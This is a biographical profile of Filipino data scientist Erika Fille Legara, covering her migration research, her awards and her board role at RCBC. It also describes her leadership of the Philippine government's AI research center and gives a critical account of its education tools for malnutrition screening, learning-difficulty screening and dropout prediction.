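In *Generalized radiation model for human migration*, Alis, Legara and Monterola (2021) revised a well-known formula for how many people move from one place to another. In the original radiation model, the share of migrants from a town of population *p* who go to a town of population *q* is *pq* / ((*p* + *s*)(*p* + *q* + *s*)), where *s* is the number of other people living at least as close to the first town as the second town is. The formula is based on the idea that people stop at nearer opportunities first. If both towns have 100,000 people, the share is one half when nobody else lives within that distance and one twelfth when 200,000 others do.

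The formula uses population to measure opportunity, which may not work in a poor country where a crowded city can mean more competition for jobs. Alis and colleagues replaced population with a weighted score that could combine it with population density and the number of amenities, such as schools, offices and leisure places. They fitted the model to the 2007 and 2010 censuses for 1,627 Philippine cities and municipalities, then used it to predict each one's population in 2015.

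The best version used only the total number of amenities and had an average error of 6.02 percent. This was 10.3 percent lower than the original model's error, a drop of about 0.7 of a percentage point. Replacing population with population density was enough to achieve more than half of this improvement.

The test was indirect because the team knew of no data on migration flows in the Philippines. A model can get a town's population right while being wrong about where the newcomers came from. Reliable amenity counts for 2007 and 2010 weren't available either, so the team estimated them from population. Alis and colleagues acknowledge this seems circular, but argue that machine learning captured more complicated relationships than a simple population formula would. The most heavily weighted amenities had more to do with leisure and tourism than with offices. This may mean that people move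 for quality of life, but the team points out that tourist areas also have jobs.

### Data in policy and the shortage of teachers

Legara made a public case for this kind of work when the MSDS was new. In PTV News' *Introducing data science as ‘future’ of policy making in PH*, she argued for basing policy on data, because intuition alone can lead to expensive and sometimes catastrophic mistakes. She gave the example of Singapore, whose government had commissioned a simulator to test what happens when part of the transport system breaks down, and had used machine learning to study how land use affects travel demand. She said the Philippines hadn't reached that point.

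A government can only do this with the data, and the migration study shows how much can be missing. In 2022, Legara told Asian Scientist that the biggest adversity in her research was the lack of a data-sharing culture, which she had seen in both Singapore and the Philippines. She hoped to adapt the methods from Singapore to cities in developing countries, and was working on a smart-city project with a smaller Philippine city.

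In September 2023 she spoke at an Asian Development Bank event about why developing countries struggle to teach AI. Her slides, *Bridging the AI Education Gap in Developing Countries*, list four needs: practitioners, trained educators, infrastructure and partnerships. Under educators, she noted a shortage of AI trainers and few chances for them to keep their skills current. Other problems included scarce mentors, unreliable internet, and difficulty getting companies and universities to work together.

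The slides don't rank these needs, but there is a good argument for putting teachers first. In 2020 AIM cited an estimate that the Philippines would need more than 340,000 data science and analytics workers by 2022. A program that admits 84 people a year can meet little of that need unless some of its graduates teach. AIM made a start with its first class, which included representatives of Mindanao State University's Iligan campus. The university wanted to set up its own data science program.

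### Awards

Most of Legara's honors from these years recognize the master's program rather than her research. In 2018 she was one of 11 recipients of The Outstanding Young Men (TOYM), an award from Junior Chamber International in the Philippines and the TOYM Foundation. She received it for education innovation, and PLDT's write-up cites her part in designing the degree and her perfect grade average in the doctoral program. In June 2019 the magazine Asia Tatler put her on its Generation T list of young leaders for preparing Filipinos for a "data driven future", according to the Asian Institute of Management's *Prof. Erika Fille T. Legara*.

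In 2020, the National Academy of Science and Technology, the Philippines' highest scientific advisory body, named Legara an Outstanding Young Scientist. In 2022, she received The Outstanding Women in the Nation's Service (TOWNS) award for advancing data science in the country. Her website also lists her in the Asia Society's 2022 class of Asia 21 Young Leaders.

The Asian Institute of Management credits her with being "Most Outstanding Scientist and Researcher" for 2023, which refers to her place on *The Asian Scientist 100*, Asian Scientist Magazine's list of 100 people. Her entry gives the TOWNS award as the reason, so it doesn't add a separate assessment of her research.

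### Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation

Legara became an independent director of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), a listed Philippine bank, on July 25, 2022. An independent director sits on the board but has no part in running the company, and is supposed to have no ties that could affect their judgment. She served on four committees, including those for risk oversight and for audit and compliance. In August 2023 she became the first Filipino to earn a certificate in cyber risk governance from the DCRO Institute, which trains board members, according to Manila Bulletin's *RCBC director becomes first Filipino honored with prestigious cyber risk governance certification* (2023).

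On January 26, 2026, RCBC moved her from its board of directors to its advisory board and gave her seat to Alberto de Larrazabal, a former chief finance officer of Ayala Corporation. The bank said in a stock exchange filing, *Change in Directors and/or Officers* (2026), that the move would allow "more hands-on collaboration" on AI and data science. That reason is plausible, since an independent director who helped build the bank's AI systems would be overseeing her own work. Legara's website still describes her as a member of the board of directors.

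## Leading a government AI research center, from trade to education

When RCBC moved Legara to its advisory board in January 2026, her main job was running a government center for AI research. The idea for the center dated from May 2021, when the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) launched the country's first AI roadmap, in which it promised a National Center for AI Research led by the private sector. Manila Bulletin's *PH to establish AI research center* (2021) describes a shared hub with full-time scientists and engineers, for companies that couldn't afford their own. The center would earn part of its income from consulting on problems such as preventing farm produce from spoiling or predicting when factory machines need maintenance.

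DTI took three years to open the Center for AI Research (CAIR), launching it in July 2024 together with a second roadmap that added generative AI. The department's 2024 budget included an extra 350.5 million pesos (about US$6 million) for the center, according to ABS-CBN's *PH sets up first AI hub for training and research*. Alfredo Pascual, then trade secretary, expected companies to eventually pay for much of the work through research contracts, reducing the need for public money. The center would also train workers and study how businesses should respond to AI's effect on jobs.

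Legara became the center's managing director. The date of her appointment is unclear, but she already had the job when she spoke to the Philippine Exporters Federation about why small firms don't use AI, while the center still belonged to DTI. Newsbytes.PH's *Newly created tech center cites benefits of AI to local SMEs* reports that she listed scarce data, workplace culture, the lack of a clear business case, cost, and a shortage of skills and understanding.

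She gave the most detail on data and culture. Many small firms keep their records in notebooks and logbooks, so they have no digital data to train a machine learning model on. Legara said the owners could fix this without special expertise by copying the records into something like Excel, and that the center would look for partners to help. Culture was a problem even in big companies, where managers saw no reason to change what had worked since the 1980s.

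She offered to have the center's staff build tools for firms that brought a problem and its data. The services were free, which made sense for firms that were still keeping records by hand. Free services seem unlikely to have led to the self-supporting center that Pascual wanted unless large companies had paid enough to cover the small ones, and the center left DTI before this could be tested.

### The move to the Department of Education

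Pascual stepped down on July 31, 2024, the same month he launched the center. By the following February, the center had moved to the Department of Education (DepEd), which runs the public schools. Education Secretary Sonny Angara told reporters that it seemed to be "no longer a priority under the current administration", so he offered to use it for education (Chi, *'This is the future'*).

This is the receiving department's account, but Pascual's successor, Cristina Roque, gave a similar one. She said that "research does not belong to the DTI" and that DepEd had the expertise, according to Malaya's *DepEd to host PH Center for AI Research* (2025). Angara gave a more practical reason for the move, saying that AI is especially useful in an organization with many problems and a lot of information to process. That fits a school system with more than 24 million learners.

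The center became the Education Center for AI Research (E-CAIR, also written ECAIR). At the launch, Legara thanked Angara for "adopting" it. Four months later, *Transforming the Philippine Education Landscape through AI and Data Science*, a slide presentation by her deputy, Ibañez (2025), still listed the center's old mission of making industry more competitive and its old vision of a country that attracts multinational companies.

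The dates of the move are unclear. DepEd (2025) announced the launch on February 20, 2025. Chi's report puts the launch on "Thursday, February 19", but that Thursday was the 20th. The legal or administrative handover may have come earlier, and some of the equipment came later. After the center was renamed, Roque gave Angara ten powerful laptops as a first step in sharing resources. It isn't clear how much of the 350.5 million pesos the center had spent by then, or whether any of it moved to DepEd with the staff.

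DepEd celebrated the center's second anniversary on November 19, 2026, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DepEd to expand AI tools for early screening, dropout prevention in 2027* (2026). That date matches neither launch, since the second anniversary of the DTI launch fell in July 2026 and that of the DepEd launch falls in February 2027. DepEd may be counting from a November 2024 event, such as an agreement with DTI or the staff's move, but that is a guess, and the organizers may just have picked a convenient day. In December 2025, Manila Bulletin's *Inside DepEd's AI initiative* (2025) described the center as less than a year old, which fits only the February 2025 launch.

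### Seven projects

DTI and DepEd promised that the center would roll out seven tools in June 2025. Sebastian Ibañez, the deputy chief AI and data officer and lead author of the Angat Dam study, presented seven projects that month, but several were far from finished. Manila Bulletin's *AI in Philippine education* (2025) reported that the malnutrition screener was still in pilot testing in September and that a prototype dashboard of natural hazards around schools was due at the end of the year.

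Most of the seven are for administrators rather than pupils. DUNONG automates the qualifying exam for school principals and analyzes the results. TALINO maps which schools lack classrooms or electricity and helps match them with private donors. SALIKSEEK uses generative AI to help DepEd staff find official education data. Daily Tribune's *DepEd rolls out AI-driven reforms to streamline school operations, target education gaps* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Legara described the main challenge as linking fragmented data systems. She had earlier made a similar point to the exporters about their notebooks.

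The project closest to her own research is PAARAL, which studies government vouchers for senior high school students who attend private schools. The team uses open map data to calculate the road distances between schools and build a network of them. The network shows which schools are isolated and where vouchers are little use because no private school is nearby. The team also compared the vouchers with tuition fees. A data scientist at the center said students still had to pay 20,000 pesos on average, despite a subsidy of 9,000. On those figures, the voucher covers less than a third of the cost, so it helps the poorest families least.

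### SIGLA: measuring children's growth

SIGLA stands for System for Intelligent Growth and Learner Anthropometry. Anthropometry is the measurement of the body. Schools use heights and weights to find children who are stunted (too short for their age) or wasted (too thin for their height), and teachers have to enter the measurements by hand.

Small mistakes in these records can change whether a child is classified as malnourished. In a hypothetical case, not one from DepEd, a seven-year-old boy who weighs 20 kilograms and is 115 centimeters tall has a body mass index of about 15, which is normal. If his teacher types 125 centimeters instead, the index drops to 12.8, low enough to count as malnourished under the World Health Organization's standard. An error in the other direction could make a malnourished child's index look normal.

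SIGLA seems to have two parts. One corrects inconsistent health records and automates the reporting. The other is a screening tool meant to detect stunted and underweight children by using computer vision to interpret images.

DepEd's estimates of time saved appear to come from the first kind. According to GMA News' *DepEd uses AI to fix data, leadership gaps without adding burden*, the department said that cleaning up the data had cut the time each teacher spends on manual entry from 3.75 hours a year to 1.87, a saving of 1.88 hours. In a statement about the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, DepEd (2026) put the total time saved at about 60,000 hours a year for some 34,000 teachers, or just under 1.8 hours each, which is close to the first estimate.

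The saving per teacher is about a quarter of a working day per year. That is useful, particularly if the records are also more accurate, but it won't change anyone's workload much. At the same summit, Elmo Domino Jose, the center's governance and delivery lead, said AI was saving "millions of hours" of teachers' time. Even two million hours would be 33 times the SIGLA estimate, and DepEd has offered no comparable figure for another tool.

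The computer vision tool can't account for the 60,000 hours, because its trial covered only ten schools, too few to employ 34,000 teachers. ECAIR's *AI Research for Philippine Education* reports that the pilot, in Metro Manila, was approved in the third quarter of 2025. EdTech Hub's *Meet Karl Satinitigan* lists it as complete, with a planned expansion to 100 schools and a potential reach of about 20,000.

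### SABAY: screening for learning and speech difficulties

SABAY (Screening using AI-Based Assistance for Young Children) is an app for Grade 2 pupils. A child does a series of short speech activities, and the app helps the teacher decide whether the child may need further assessment. It doesn't diagnose children. DepEd calls it a triage system, meaning it sorts children so that the few available specialists can see those most likely to need them.

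The project was still at the design stage in April 2025, when Legara said the team wanted results that teachers could interpret and use to decide how to support a child. The center was working with DepEd's student inclusion division, health professionals and special education practitioners, according to Manila Bulletin's *DepEd leverages AI to identify disabilities early in schools* (2025). Philippine law already requires the government to run a "Child Find System" for learners with disabilities. By September the team had narrowed the tool to dyslexia and speech sound disorders.

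DepEd says a SABAY screening takes about 14.5 minutes, compared with up to two hours for existing tools. Screening a class of 40 would therefore take just under 10 hours instead of up to 80. The comparison somewhat favors SABAY because it compares a typical time with a maximum. Newsbytes.PH's *DepEd expands testing of AI screening tool for Grade 2 pupils* (2026) identifies the slower tool as the Multi-Factored Assessment Tool, which, judging by its name, probably covers more than speech and reading.

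Accuracy matters more than speed here. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 pupils have a difficulty, and the app catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. These numbers are invented, but they would be respectable for a quick screening test. The app would flag 45 children correctly and 95 by mistake, so only about a third of the children it sent to specialists would need help. Five children with a difficulty would go unnoticed, perhaps for longer than before, because their teachers had seen a reassuring result.

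Language could make the errors worse for some children than others. The Philippines has well over a hundred languages, and a child who speaks Cebuano at home may pronounce Filipino words differently from a child in Manila. Software trained mainly on Manila speech could mistake an accent for a disorder. The team planned to start collecting data in Metro Manila, then tested the app in ten schools across five regions. Testing in several regions is a sensible way to look for this problem, but ten schools is a small sample for a system with about 48,000 public schools, where DepEd plans a national rollout in 2027.

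A third tool, Talaan (Filipino for "list" or "record"), flags learners at risk of dropping out. DepEd plans to expand it to 300 schools in 2027, a more cautious step than taking SABAY nationwide.

### Who has checked the tools

The figures for time saved and number of schools come from DepEd or its partners. DepEd doesn't seem to have published an error rate for SIGLA, SABAY or Talaan, and no independent evaluation of them seems to exist.

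The closest to an independent view comes from EdTech Hub, whose AI Observatory ran a program for six education ministries from July 2025 to March 2026, funded by the British government. The Philippines was the only Southeast Asian country in it. EdTech Hub set out to gather evidence on whether AI helps education systems work better, but it also gave the Philippine team coaching and an innovation manager, Karl Satinitigan, who worked to build officials' trust in the tools. EdTech Hub is therefore a partner in the project and would find it awkward to report that the project had failed.

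A proper test of SABAY would be fairly simple. Specialists could assess a random sample of pupils, including some the app had cleared, without knowing its results, and then compare their findings with the app's for each language group. DepEd could do this during the first stage of the 2027 rollout and stop the rollout if the results were poor.

### Her views on governance, and the concerns of others

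Legara has argued in office that AI needs enforceable rules. At a forum on June 11, 2025, she said that "without governance, AI exposes people to very real harm", and named discrimination, misinformation and exclusion. The Philippine Institute for Development Studies (PIDS), a government think tank, co-hosted the forum and published an account of it (PIDS, 2025). She said ethical principles were "just theory" until an organization assigned responsibility and enforced them at every stage, from a system's design to its retirement. She also wanted controls to be proportionate to the risk, so that they wouldn't block useful work.

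She described three layers of review at E-CAIR. Developers and data scientists check compliance daily, a separate team reviews risks and documentation, and an AI Governance Council oversees strategy, particularly for high-risk projects. A tool that labels seven-year-olds as possibly disabled should go to the council. This is more concrete than most statements of AI ethics, but the accountability is internal, so its value depends on whether the council can refuse a project the minister has already announced.

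In a second account of the forum, PIDS (2025) reported broader worries from other speakers. Aniceto Orbeta, then president of the institute, warned that AI could increase inequality without inclusive policies. Angelo Jimenez, the president of the University of the Philippines, raised privacy and asked whom the technology should serve. Privacy is pressing for these projects, which handle children's speech, body measurements and school records. A voice or an image is far easier to trace to a particular child than the anonymous smart-card records that Legara studied in Singapore.

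DepEd's answers have been general. Angara has promised to protect learners and said the department moved slowly on purpose, because some countries had rushed into AI and lost public trust. In these remarks, he hasn't addressed practical matters such as how long DepEd keeps a recording or whether parents can refuse.

At the February 2025 launch, Roman Romulo, who chaired the basic education committee in the House of Representatives, called AI the future but urged DepEd not to lose focus on "reading, reading, reading". SABAY partly addresses his concern because it helps identify children who have trouble learning to read. But it can't teach them, and faster screening is of little use to a school that has nobody to refer them to.

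Around the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Legara said the partnership with EdTech Hub meant that "we are not building in isolation", and that the team designed its systems together with schools while learning from other countries. The ten-school trials fit that description, though they don't show how much influence teachers had on the designs.

### NAICRI and her present position

E-CAIR is one of several government bodies working on AI. EdTech Hub's *Three months into AI Observatory's Ministries Challenge* describes a crowded and fragmented field in which the science department leads on the national roadmap while other agencies pursue their own programs. The center's team was looking for support across government to help the center last, understandably, since one department had already given it up.

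In February 2026 the science department launched the National Artificial Intelligence Center for Research and Innovation (NAICRI). It is separate from Legara's center, CAIR, which remains part of DepEd. NAICRI's name is easy to confuse with CAIR's, and even easier to confuse with that of the National Center for AI Research, which DTI promised in 2021.

DepEd named her as E-CAIR's managing director in February 2026, and the Daily Tribune still gave her that title on April 30. She has presumably stayed on since. Her position at AIM is less certain. A 2024 conference biography called her a former associate professor, but the school's faculty list still had her on leave in August 2026. The list is the better guide, and it suggests that she could return to teaching.
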